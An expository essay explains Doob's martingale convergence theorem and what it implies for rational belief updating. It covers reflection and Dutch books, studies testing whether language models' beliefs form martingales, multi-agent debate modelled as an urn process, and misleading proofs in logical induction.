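# Doob's martingale convergence theorem and the argument that rational beliefs must settle

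## What Doob's theorem says about changing beliefs

Doob's martingale convergence theorem is a result in probability theory about quantities that change at random with no expected drift up or down. If such a quantity also stays between two fixed bounds, then with probability one its values settle toward some limit. The French mathematician Paul Lévy introduced these driftless sequences, called martingales, in 1934, and the American Joseph Doob developed their theory in the 1940s. Ying and Degenne (2022) sketch that history in *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib* and then verify the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

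The theorem interests philosophers and people who write about AI because a rational person's degree of belief looks like one of these quantities. It lies between 0 and 1, and someone who updates on evidence in the standard Bayesian way cannot expect, on average, to end up more confident than she is now. This seems to imply that anyone who reasons well must eventually stop changing her mind, but how much of that follows depends on the details.

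### Two tosses of a coin

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin twice. Before any toss, the right credence that both tosses will land heads is 1/4. If the first toss lands heads, the credence rises to 1/2, and if it lands tails, the credence drops to 0. After the second toss, the credence is either 1 or 0.

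The observer's information grows as this happens: at first she knows nothing, then one toss, then both. A growing record of this kind, in which nothing once learned is lost, is a filtration. The conditional expectation of a quantity is its average value given what the record holds so far. After a first head, for instance, the conditional expectation of her final credence is ½·1 + ½·0 = ½, which is exactly the credence she already has. The same is true at the start, since ½·½ + ½·0 = ¼. That makes her credences a martingale: a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. In symbols, with Xₙ for the credence at stage n and Fₙ for the record at that stage,

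E(Xₙ₊₁ | Fₙ) = Xₙ.

The word "martingale" comes from gambling, and Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, explains it as the changing fortune of a gambler who bets only at fair odds. He also notes that, as in the coin example, the probabilities of any claim given any growing record of information form a martingale.

For a single piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up, the derivation takes one line:

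P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E) = P(H | E)·P(E) + P(H | not-E)·P(not-E).

The left side is the present credence in H, and the right side is the future credence averaged over the two possible outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, named this rule in a 2007 post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which accusers treated both fear and calm as proof of guilt. By this rule, if fear is evidence of guilt, calm must be evidence of innocence.

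The rule allows a person to predict which way her credence will move, as Joe Carlsmith points out in his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). It requires only that the expected change be zero. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in the newspaper, should be 99% sure that her credence will go up. It will rise by one percentage point if she is right and fall by ninety-nine if she is wrong, so the average change, weighted by probability, is zero. People often take the rule to forbid such predictions, and the mistake appears even in technical work. *Martingale Score* (2025), which proposes a test of whether language models update rationally, correctly defines the martingale property in terms of the expected posterior, but then explains it as meaning that the direction of an update should be unpredictable from the prior.

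### Why a credence cannot swing forever

Doob's theorem implies that if successive credences X₀, X₁, X₂, … in a claim form a martingale, they almost surely converge to a limit. "Almost surely" means with probability one according to a stated probability measure, so there may still be exceptions with probability zero.

The proof is a story about a bettor. Zhou (2023), in *Unit 5*, a set of lecture notes, tells it about the stock market, and it carries over easily. Imagine a ticket on the claim that always trades at a price equal to the current credence. Pick two levels, a and b, with a the lower. The bettor buys a ticket as soon as the price is at a or below, sells it as soon as the price is at b or above, and then waits for the next chance to buy. Every completed round (an "upcrossing") earns at least b − a. When play stops the bettor may be stuck with one unsold ticket, but it cost at most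 a and a price cannot go below 0, so it loses at most a. If Uₙ is the number of upcrossings completed by stage n, then

profit ≥ (b − a)·Uₙ − a.

Now use the martingale property. Every purchase is a bet at fair odds, and no rule for deciding when to buy and sell can turn a run of fair bets into one with a positive expected profit, provided the rule does not look into the future. Aldous calls this the conservation of fairness. The expected profit is therefore zero, and rearranging gives

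E(Uₙ) ≤ a/(b − a).

With a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the bound is 2. A reasoner whose credences form a martingale should expect her credence to rise from 0.4 or lower to 0.6 or higher at most twice on average, however long she collects evidence.

Since the bound does not depend on n, it also applies to the average number of crossings over the whole infinite future. A count with a finite average is finite with probability one, so for any particular pair of fractions a and b, the probability that the credence crosses between them infinitely often is zero. A credence that never converges must keep returning to some low region and some high region, so it crosses infinitely often between two fractions in the gap. There are only countably many pairs of fractions, and the probability that at least one of countably many probability-zero events occurs is still zero. So the credence converges with probability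 one.

Without fixed bounds, a martingale may never settle. The fortune of a gambler who wins or loses one dollar on each toss of a fair coin is a martingale, and it never settles. A martingale can fail to settle even if each possible history stays within its own bounds. Zhou constructs one that, after some point, moves among −1, 0 and 1 forever. Doob's general condition is that the average absolute value must stay below a fixed limit. Zhou's martingale violates this condition because it makes very rare, very large jumps. Credences always meet it because they lie between 0 and 1.

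Aldous checked a version of the crossing bound against real prices. In the race for the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, one candidate after another seemed to surge and collapse, and commentators thought this unusual. If prediction-market prices are martingales, a bettor's argument like the one above shows that the expected number of falls from 20% to 10%, summed over all candidates, is 8. There were 7, so by this measure the fluctuations were ordinary. Nobody has proved that market prices must be martingales, and Aldous treats it as a hypothesis.

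### How much a credence can move

The crossing bound limits swings across one particular gap. A second calculation limits movement of every kind. Given what a reasoner knows at any stage, her next change has mean zero, so changes at different stages are uncorrelated and their squares simply add:

E((Xₙ − p)²) = the sum of the expected squared changes up to stage n,

where p is the starting credence. The left side is the variance of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 and has mean p, and no such variance exceeds p(1 − p). So the expected squared changes, added up over a whole lifetime of inquiry, come to at most p(1 − p). From a start of 0.5 that is 0.25. A move of size 0.1 uses up 0.01 of it, which leaves room for an expected 25 such moves at most.

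Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this inequality into an identity. They measure uncertainty by X(1 − X), which is greatest at a credence of one half and zero at certainty, and movement by the sum of squared changes. Over any stretch of time, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This holds because, for one step from X to Y, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2X − 1)(X − Y), which averages to zero since the expected value of Y is X. If the question eventually resolves, the expected total movement is exactly p(1 − p).

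In the two-coin example, the starting uncertainty is ¼·¾ = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the credence goes from 25% to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the credence goes to 50% and then to 0 or 1, for a movement of 5/16. Each happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty.

One can use the identity to detect irrational updating without knowing what the right beliefs would have been. For a question that starts at 50% and resolves, a rational reasoner has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 5, and Augenblick and Rabin lower that cutoff to about 2.07 with more work. They also applied the identity to more than three thousand forecasters who gave running probabilities on nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasters' probabilities moved about 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. On the betting exchange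 Betfair, the movement in prices was close to the gain in certainty, once Augenblick and Rabin had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

The bound depends on squaring the changes, and no similar bound exists for the total distance a credence travels. For example, a random walk that starts at 0.5 and moves in steps of 0.001 takes 250,000 steps on average to reach 0 or 1, which is a total distance of 250. A reasoner's credence can therefore be certain to settle eventually and still move a great deal first.

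Thomas Kwa applied this arithmetic to AI risk in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. Suppose a person's credence that AI will destroy humanity starts at 50% and moves up or down by one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0 or 100%. That takes 2,500 steps on average, or four or five a week if they are spread evenly over ten years. Kwa conceded that real evidence causes bigger jumps, but still thought an ideal market price should move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

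The weak spot is the assumption that the steps are small, which a commenter named Lawrence challenged. A martingale can also move in large steps. If the steps are ten points each, the expected number of steps is 25. Or suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years, with no warning signs. Each quiet week then lowers her credence by roughly a tenth of a point, and her only update of more than one point comes in the week of the catastrophe, if there is one. Her expected movement is 0.25, the same as for Kwa's reasoner, but practically all of it comes from one jump that may never happen.

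Kwa and Lawrence ended up agreeing that models of both kinds exist, though they thought the no-warning model would almost never fit a sufficiently smart observer. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about how evidence on AI arrives, which the martingale property doesn't determine. The property limits the expected number of large moves but sets no minimum on the number of small ones.

### How far a credence can climb

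Someone with a low credence may want to know how likely she is ever to reach a high one. The bettor gives the answer again. Buy a ticket at today's price p and sell it if the price ever reaches some level c. The bet is fair, so the expected proceeds equal p, and they are at least c times the chance of getting to c. Hence

P(the credence ever reaches c) ≤ p/c.

By this result, called the maximal inequality, a belief at 10% has at most a one-third chance of ever reaching 30%. The inequality also sharpens the earlier bound on swings. A belief at 0.4 or below has at most a two-thirds chance of ever reaching 0.6. Each further upcrossing requires the belief to return to 0.4 or below and rise to 0.6 again, so the chance of ten upcrossings is at most (2/3)¹⁰, which is under 2%.

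High credences in outcomes that don't happen are still fairly common. If two teams are evenly matched and the win probability moves without jumps, each team has a chance of 0.5/0.9, about 56%, of reaching 90% at some point in the game. One in ten of the teams that reach 90% goes on to lose, so, counting both teams, the eventual loser will have reached 90% in about 11% of games. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, derive this figure and compare the predicted distribution of losers' highest win probabilities with ESPN's live forecasts. They found no clear departure from the prediction in 1,832 American football games, but in 8,261 basketball games, peaks that should have occurred in 10% of games occurred in 13%. The basketball forecasts may overreact to events in the game, though Pipping-Gamón and Wyner say that flaws in the published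 series could produce the same pattern.

One can check the inequality across thousands of games by counting, but Carlsmith applies it to a question that will resolve only once. In his version, a person should give at most a 1/x chance to her credence ever growing x-fold. Someone who now puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% should think it at most 50% likely that she will ever be at 2%, and at most 10% likely that she will ever be at 10%. If her estimate is now one in five million, a figure Carlsmith takes from the philosopher David Thorstad, she should give at most a one in ten thousand chance to it ever going above 0.2%.

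He is criticising people, himself included, who fully expect AI to become much more impressive and would be frightened if they saw it, but whose current estimates of the risk reflect none of that fear. He had published an estimate of 5% for catastrophe by 2070, and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% given such AI, but he realised he expected to be much more scared than that when he encountered it.

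A rise in credence can still be predictable. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat heads down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passenger's credence in dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. She can't predict a rise to 50%, but she should be 80% confident that she will see no sign and that her credence will rise to 10%.

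A credence of 10% can properly have a 60% chance of falling to 5%, as long as it has a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. The inequality limits falls in a credence only when applied to the opposite claim. A person who is 99.99% sure of doom has a credence of 0.01% in survival, and should give at most a 1% chance to that credence ever reaching 1%.

If one person's worry about AI grows tenfold, that doesn't prove much, since events with a probability of one in ten do happen. The same change in many people proves less than it seems to, because they have mostly been watching the same news, and a single surprise could have moved them all. The inequality is more useful beforehand, when a person can check whether her current credence fits what she expects to see and how she expects to react. Even then, it applies only if she trusts her later credences. Carlsmith's own exception is the nervous flyer,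 who knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up on the plane and is right not to raise it now.

### What the limit is

Nothing so far determines the value to which the credence converges. Lévy's theorem shows that, almost surely, it is the probability of the claim given all the evidence the reasoner ever receives. For any event she will have observed by some stage, her average credence at every later stage, taken across the histories in which the event occurs, equals the proportion of those histories in which the claim is true. Because credences are bounded, the limit has the same average. The probability given the total evidence is defined by having these averages over every observable event, so the limit is that probability.

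That probability is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, provided the full evidence settles the claim, even if no finite part of the evidence does. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, discusses someone who watches an endless series of coin tosses and considers claims about the whole series, such as that it is periodic. Only the full series decides such a claim, but as she watches, her credence converges almost surely to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false.

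If the total evidence leaves the claim open, the limit can be any value between 0 and 1. Suppose a coin lies under a cup that nobody ever lifts, and a reasoner makes infinitely many observations unrelated to the coin. Her credence in heads stays at 0.5, so it converges as Doob's theorem says, but she never learns how the coin landed.

All of this assumes that the same probability measure gives both the credences and the averages over possible futures. If the tosses follow some other measure, her credences can drift systematically, and the bettor's game is no longer fair.

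The information also has to be nested, meaning that nothing is forgotten. Suppose the first of the two coins lands heads and the second tails. Someone who remembers only the first toss on even days and only the second on odd days will have a credence in "both heads" that alternates between ½ and 0 forever. Each credence is the correct probability given what she remembers that day, but the sequence doesn't converge because her records do not form a filtration.

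The proof step that combined countably many events of probability zero relied on countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of a union of countably many mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Some philosophers reject that axiom. Also, the conclusion holds almost surely according to the measure that represents the reasoner's own beliefs. Huttegger accepts the critics' point that the theorem therefore shows only that the reasoner expects her credence to converge. There can be histories in which her credence swings forever, but she assigns the set of all such histories probability zero.

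## The argument that a self-trusting reasoner must expect to settle

In the coin examples, the observer changes her credence by conditioning on the result of a toss. Many changes of mind involve nothing so definite. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey liked the example of a glance at a piece of cloth by candlelight, which can make someone more confident that the cloth is green without making her certain of any statement. He held that such changes can be perfectly rational, a view known as radical probabilism. This view seemed to prevent him from using the convergence theorems, because, as the philosopher of science John Earman had pointed out, the ones Bayesians usually cite concern agents who become certain of their evidence.

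Brian Skyrms replied in *Convergence in Radical Probabilism* (1994) that Doob's theorem applies even if we say nothing about evidence. His agent goes into a black box with one credence and comes out with another, and it doesn't matter whether she observed something inside or only thought.

1. The agent will have a credence in a claim A at each of an endless series of times, and she now has credences about what those later credences will be.
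2. A rational agent's credences do not expose her to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets, each acceptable to her, that together guarantee her a loss.
3. She escapes a Dutch book only if she satisfies the reflection principle: on the supposition that her future credence in A will be x, her present credence in A is x.
4. If she satisfies it at every stage, given all her credences up to then, her credences form a martingale.
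5. Her credences about the whole infinite series are countably additive.
6. By Doob's theorem, she is therefore certain that her credence in A will converge.

### The bets behind self-trust

Michael Goldstein and Bas van Fraassen devised the Dutch book for reflection in the early 1980s, and Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets it out bet by bet. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that tomorrow she will be 80% confident of rain on Sunday. On the supposition that this happens, though, her present credence in rain is only 50%. A bookie who knows this offers her three bets, each at a price she considers fair when she makes it:

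- Today she sells him, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. The sale is off unless her credence tomorrow is 80%.
- Today she also bets on her own credence. She wins $18 if it is 80% tomorrow and loses $12 if it isn't.
- Tomorrow, if her credence is 80%, she buys the ticket back for $80.

If her credence goes to 80%, she loses $30 on the ticket and wins $18, for a net loss of $12. If it doesn't, she also loses $12. The bookie can reverse the bets if she errs in the other direction.

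Conservation of expected evidence follows from reflection in one line. Writing X₁ for tomorrow's credence,

P(A) = Σ P(A | X₁ = x)·P(X₁ = x) = Σ x·P(X₁ = x) = E(X₁).

Skyrms considers an agent who expects to have a credence of 0.99 at every even time and 0.01 at every odd time. Reflection rules her out because it would require her present credence to be both 0.99 and 0.01. We need Doob's theorem only for less obvious cases, such as an agent who can't say when her credence will swing but thinks there is a 5% chance it will swing forever.

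### Why calibration is not enough

The fourth step has to mention all her credences up to then. It would not be enough to require that each day's credences be calibrated, meaning that events given probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. The forgetful coin-watcher of the previous section, who remembers one toss on one day and the other toss on the next, is a counterexample. Let A again be "both coins landed heads".

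Over many repetitions of the two tosses, her credence on any given day is ½ in half the cases, and A is true in half of those. In the other cases her credence is 0 and A is false, so she is perfectly calibrated every day. Before the tosses, she can also trust her credence on any single later day. For example, conditional on her credence being ½ on day 50, the probability of A is ½. Yet her credence swings between 0 and ½ forever whenever the two coins land differently, which happens half the time.

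On some days, she does not trust the credence she will have the next day. When she remembers a head on an odd day, her credence is ½, but the next day it will be ½ or 0 with equal chances, which averages ¼. Calibration does not prevent endless swings, because it only relates each day's credence to the truth. The martingale condition prevents them by requiring each day's credence to equal the expected value of the next day's.

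### When a future opinion deserves no trust

Reflection looks wrong when someone foresees that her judgement will become unreliable. Briggs sorts the counterexamples into six types. In David Christensen's, you are about to take a drug, LSQ, that will make you 99% confident that you can fly by flapping your arms. Reflection requires you to be 99% confident of it now. In William Talbott's, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this meal, remembering only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection requires you to be 10% confident that there is spaghetti in front of you. Patrick Maher imagines a magician so eloquent that he will convince you he knows how a coin landed, whether or not he does. In Frank Arntzenius's case, travellers who reach a city by sea have their memories replaced with memories of a mountain route, so those who crossed the mountains end up unsure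 that they did. Briggs adds an agnostic who expects that the atmosphere of a certain PhD programme would make her a believer.

The remaining case, from Luc Bovens, is less convincing. A scientist at a small university thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that scientists in her position usually come to doubt such discoveries within three months, and with good reason. If she really expects good evidence against her hypothesis, her present confidence is too high, because it should equal the probability-weighted average of the confidence she would have after each possible piece of evidence. So she should lower her confidence now, though the example can make it seem right to stand by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives.

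In the other cases the Dutch book still works, but Briggs argues that it exposes self-doubt rather than incoherence. A bookie can make money from the future drug-taker by waiting until she has taken LSQ and then selling her an expensive ticket that pays if she can fly. Believing today that she can fly would not reduce her loss. Briggs therefore restricts the principle to an agent who is certain that she will respond to true evidence by conditioning on it. With this restriction, reflection follows from the probability axioms and a few idealisations, including that the agent knows her own credences. An agent who is nearly certain that she will update this way should come close to satisfying reflection.

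Skyrms replies instead that drugs and forgetting are not learning, and the argument is about learning. Huttegger defends reflection in a similar way. This reply is reasonable, but it changes what the argument proves. In a black box there is no evidence to inspect, so it is hard to say what makes a change count as learning except that the agent would defer to it in advance. The third step is then close to a definition, and the argument shows only that someone who regards all her future changes of mind as learning must expect to settle. This is still useful to know, because trust from one step to the next doesn't obviously rule out endless swings.

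Even if she has some distrust, her credence still converges if the sizes of the expected drifts, upward and downward, add up to a finite total over her whole future. Subtracting the accumulated drift from her credence leaves a martingale to which Doob's theorem applies. But a small violation at every step can prevent convergence. For example, a credence that climbs by 0.001 a day from 0.4 to 0.6, descends at the same rate, and repeats this forever never converges, though it never misses the martingale condition by more than 0.001.

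### Can a rational person predict her own drift?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst raises a more worrying objection, because it involves no drugs or forgetting. In his work on rational polarisation, he argues that predictable shifts in belief can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous and leaves a person rightly unsure what she ought to believe.

His standard example is a word puzzle. Someone sees a string of letters and gaps, and a fair coin decides whether some English word completes it (heads) or none does (tails). If there is a word, she may well find it and so learn that the coin landed heads. If there isn't, she can't rule out that she missed one. Suppose her credence in heads should rise to 1 if there is a word and fall only to ⅓ if there isn't. It started at ½, and its expected value after the search is ½·1 + ½·⅓ = ⅔. She can foresee this upward drift, but she should still be glad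 to look at the puzzle, because her credence moves toward the truth in both cases.

The obvious reply is that if she can tell her credence is ⅓, she can infer that the coin landed tails, because in this model that credence occurs only after tails. She should then drop her credence to 0 immediately, which eliminates the drift. If she doesn't, the reflection bookie's three bets, with tickets that pay $1, earn him about 17 cents however the coin lands. Dorst's defender can answer that the bookie is relying on a clear view of which opinion her evidence supports, which she doesn't have.

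I think the reply succeeds for the agent in Skyrms's argument, who knows her own credences and keeps a record of them. It is less comforting for people, who often can't say how confident their evidence entitles them to be. But even their credences can settle despite predictable drift. Doob also proved convergence for bounded submartingales, sequences whose expected next value is never below the present one. A credence can't exceed 1, which limits how far it can drift upward, so it could swing forever only if it kept drifting in both directions.

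### Countable additivity and the meaning of "certain"

The bound on swings from the previous section holds over any finite stretch of time without countable additivity. The agent needs that axiom only to extend the bound to the infinite future.

Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, rejected countable additivity. He thought a person could coherently regard a lottery over all the whole numbers as fair. The axiom rules this out, because each number would have probability zero although some number is certain to win. Suppose such a lottery picks the day when an agent's credence, fixed at ½ until then, starts alternating forever between 0.4 and 0.6. For any particular day, she is certain that the alternation will not have started by then, so the martingale condition holds with probability one at every stage. But she is also certain that it will start eventually,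 so she is certain that her credence will never settle.

There is a Dutch book against her too. For each number, she would give away a ticket that pays $1 if that number wins, and once she has given them all away she is sure to lose $1. But this takes infinitely many bets, whereas the Dutch book for reflection takes three. Someone can therefore accept reflection at every stage and still refuse the fifth step. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, derives the martingale property from coherence over time alone and recovers additivity only with further assumptions. He finds additivity less problematic for probabilities of probabilities, which are the kind the convergence argument uses. Without the axiom, convergence holds only for some probability assignments, which a chapter of *Essays on Learning and Induction* characterises.

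Even if we grant every premise, the agent's certainty that she will settle is only her own opinion, and it may be wrong. The argument also doesn't show when her credence will stop changing much. And because the black box hides whatever evidence she has, the argument doesn't show that the limit will be accurate.

### Tests on language models

A real reasoner may or may not satisfy the martingale condition, and researchers have begun to test whether language models do. In *Martingale Score*, a second model reads a model's reasoning and assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the belief expressed at each point. The score is the slope from regressing changes in belief on the belief before each change. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which the paper calls entrenchment.

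The experiments tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. They averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. A slope of 0.1 means that a belief at 0.8 gains 0.04 more per step, on average, than a belief at 0.4. Telling the models to think critically lowered the average score only from 0.075 to 0.072. On forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero tended to forecast worse.

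A slope of zero would not have shown that the condition holds, since a model that raised every belief by 0.05 would also have a slope of zero. Noise in the judge's readings also lowers the slope, because when the judge overestimates a belief, the next reading will probably be lower, which looks like a correction. When noise makes up a tenth of the variance in the measured starting beliefs, a perfectly rational reasoner gets a slope of about −0.1. This noise therefore can't explain the positive slopes, which indicate entrenchment.

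Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, corrected for this noise and found the opposite failure, in which models overreacted to data. Five newer models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of simulated experiments on seven datasets, such as protein variants and reaction conditions, and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. A judge estimated from their reasoning how likely they thought each option was to belong to the best candidate. The slopes were negative at every step, whether or not the prompt revealed the chemistry. Beliefs also moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified, by Augenblick and Rabin's measure. They moved about three times as much after the first batch as they did later.

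The two results are compatible. In the first study the models mostly reasoned without new information, and in the second they received a stream of noisy results. But the models and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish that the data caused the difference in results.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, did not need a judge. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view, and computed the exact probability it gave each option. If those probabilities form a martingale, their average across many runs should stay flat. The average drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Most of the drift disappeared when the model started with five answers it had produced independently. As the paper notes, a flat average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. The forgetful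 coin-watcher, for example, would pass this test because her credence averages ¼ every day.

### A debate that settles without improving

A reasoner can satisfy the condition without learning anything. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models a debate in which several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Each agent behaves like an urn containing balls of a different colour for each possible answer. It answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, and after each round it adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has read, including its own.

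Suppose five agents each start with three balls for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 0.6 chance of answering correctly. Each agent then reads five answers, of which three are correct on average. Its expected total is six correct balls out of ten, so its expected chance of answering correctly is still 0.6. In general, if an agent's belief in the correct answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, its expected belief doesn't change. Doob's theorem then implies that the beliefs settle, but where they settle depends on luck in the early rounds, and the group can settle on the wrong answer.

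This martingale differs from the one in the coin example, because it averages over debates in which the correct answer is fixed. A Bayesian who receives real evidence does better than that. If the claim is true and her credence is X, her expected next credence, averaged over the histories in which the claim is true, is

X + Var(next credence)/X,

where the variance is the one she herself expects. For two coins that do both land heads, her credence goes from ¼ to ½ to 1. A flat expected belief in the correct answer therefore means that the exchange is bringing in no net evidence about which answer is correct.

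The experiments fit this fairly well. With five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round. A simple majority vote on the initial answers was right 76.9% of the time on average, against 73.8% for the best form of debate and 72.1% for a single agent. When Choi and colleagues changed the debate so that any agent that gave the correct answer kept it, accuracy after five rounds on a formal logic test rose from 50% to 68%. This method is impractical because it requires knowing the answers, but it shows how much favoring correct answers can improve accuracy.

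Several papers from 2026 look for practical ways to make beliefs drift toward the correct answer. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have agents state their confidence and give more weight to confident answers. If confident answers are more often correct, the belief in the correct answer becomes a submartingale and rises on average. Language models tend to be overconfident, so the team first trained its models to report confidence accurately. Combined with more varied starting answers, this method raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic to 61.9%, from 54.8% for a majority vote, but the gain on the full benchmark that includes the logic test was only half a point.

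*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a step in which each agent evaluates the arguments itself instead of only counting answers. If its evaluation favours the correct answer more than its current belief does, its belief in that answer drifts upward. But each round adds balls to the urn, so the same advantage moves the belief less and less, and the guaranteed gain grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The agents also become more alike as the debate continues. In the paper's analysis, five agents whose answers have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent voters, which helps explain why long debates can do worse than short ones.

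Other work questions whether the symmetry in the theorem has to hold. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the neutral result with a different model of debate, in which a single response strongly tied to the right idea raises expected correctness in the next round. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the urn model needs a fixed list of answers, which creative writing doesn't have. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out improvement in creative writing, but that is no reason to expect it.

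The most direct remedy is to give the agents different evidence to share. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, had three agents forecast 375 questions from a prediction market. All three saw the most relevant half of the documents on each question, and the rest were divided among them, so each agent had evidence the others could learn about only from its written reasons. Accuracy was 77.9%, between 4 and 8 percentage points above the strongest rival methods. When all the agents had the same documents, most of the benefit of deliberation disappeared.

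## Beliefs that change by thinking: logical induction and misleading proofs

Someone who wonders whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 can find out by calculation, without observing anything, and her credence may change several times along the way. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this example to show that ordinary probability theory cannot describe such a reasoner. The theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and she must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. In general, the rules give every theorem probability 1 from the start. Her credences in theorems therefore never change, and Doob's theorem applies to them only trivially. Skyrms's black box doesn't remove the difficulty, because the agent who comes out of it must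 still obey the rules of probability.

An obvious repair is to require her prior to obey only the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if", which a computer can check. She treats each new proof as an observation and conditions on it, as she would on a coin toss. Her credences are then a martingale according to her prior, and they can change with new proofs, but they can also swing forever.

### How true statements can mislead

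Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, proved several results of this kind in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. The simplest, which he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, applies to any prior P that a computer can calculate and that gives every theorem a positive probability. Let φ be any sentence whose credence under P is strictly between 0 and 1.

The first step is to show that some theorem ψ has a probability of at most ½ given φ. Suppose instead that every theorem had a probability above ½ given φ. Every refutable sentence is the negation of a theorem, so it would have a probability below ½. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by calculating this probability and comparing it with ½, and it would always reach an answer. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for arithmetic, so there must be a theorem ψ with P(ψ | φ) ≤ ½.

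Now show the reasoner a proof of "φ implies ψ". The statement is true, because ψ is a theorem. If φ is false, the implication holds automatically, and if φ is true, it holds only if ψ does. By Bayes' rule,

new odds of φ = old odds × P(ψ | φ) ≤ ½ × old odds.

A credence of 0.5 drops to 0.33 or lower. Her new credences also come from a computable prior, so another suitable theorem exists, and the next proof lowers her credence to 0.2 or less. Her credence rises if someone finds a theorem that has a probability of at most ½ given not-φ and proves to her that not-φ implies it. By alternating the two kinds of proof, someone who tells her only truths can push her credence up and down for as long as φ remains undecided.

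A simple example shows why she falls for this. Suppose φ and ψ are independent and each has probability ½, so four combinations of truth and falsehood are equally likely. "φ implies ψ" rules out the combination in which φ is true and ψ is false. Of the three that remain, φ is true in one, so her credence in φ is ⅓. If she then learned ψ itself, her credence in φ would go back to ½. She was misled because she heard about ψ only as a consequence of φ. Mathematicians sometimes react similarly. In Demski's example, a person may come to doubt the axiom of choice on learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, by which one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size.

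The problem can arise even if ψ isn't withheld forever. For a closely related kind of update, in which the reasoner conditions on the fact that a theorem is provable, Demski shows how to insert misleading proofs into any sequence of theorems so that some credences never converge. The problem also affects sentences that can be decided, since a bad order of proofs can make the reasoner almost certain of something that she later sees refuted. Her own search for proofs might come across them in a bad order, even without a malicious teacher.

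### Why this does not contradict Doob

Let t₁, t₂, … be the statements she learns. After n of them, her credence in φ is

P(φ and t₁ and … and tₙ) / P(t₁ and … and tₙ).

The numerator and denominator can only fall as n grows, so each has a limit. If the denominator's limit is above zero, the fraction converges. Her credence can therefore fail to converge only if her prior gave probability zero to all the statements being true together.

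In the example with halved odds, her probability for "φ implies ψ" is ¾ when her credence is ½. When her credence is ⅓, her probability for the statement that brings her back to ½ is ⅔. Each round trip halves the prior probability of everything she has heard, so ten bring it below one in a thousand. According to her prior, a long series of swings is very unlikely and an endless one has probability zero, as Doob's theorem requires. But the statements are theorems, so they are all true, and her swings are one of the exceptions that "almost surely" allows.

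She also ignores how someone chose what to show her. Demski reports a colleague's comparison with a ball pit. If another person hands you the balls, what you should conclude about the colours in the pit depends on how that person picks them.

### A prior over what comes next

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that avoids endless swings by including the order of the announcements. Every sentence S has a positive weight μ(S), and the weights add up to 1. A random process draws sentences one at a time according to these weights and discards any that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner treats the resulting list as what she will be told, in order. Her credence in φ is the probability that φ appears somewhere on the list. When someone proves S to her, she conditions on S being the next item, which is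 more specific than S being true.

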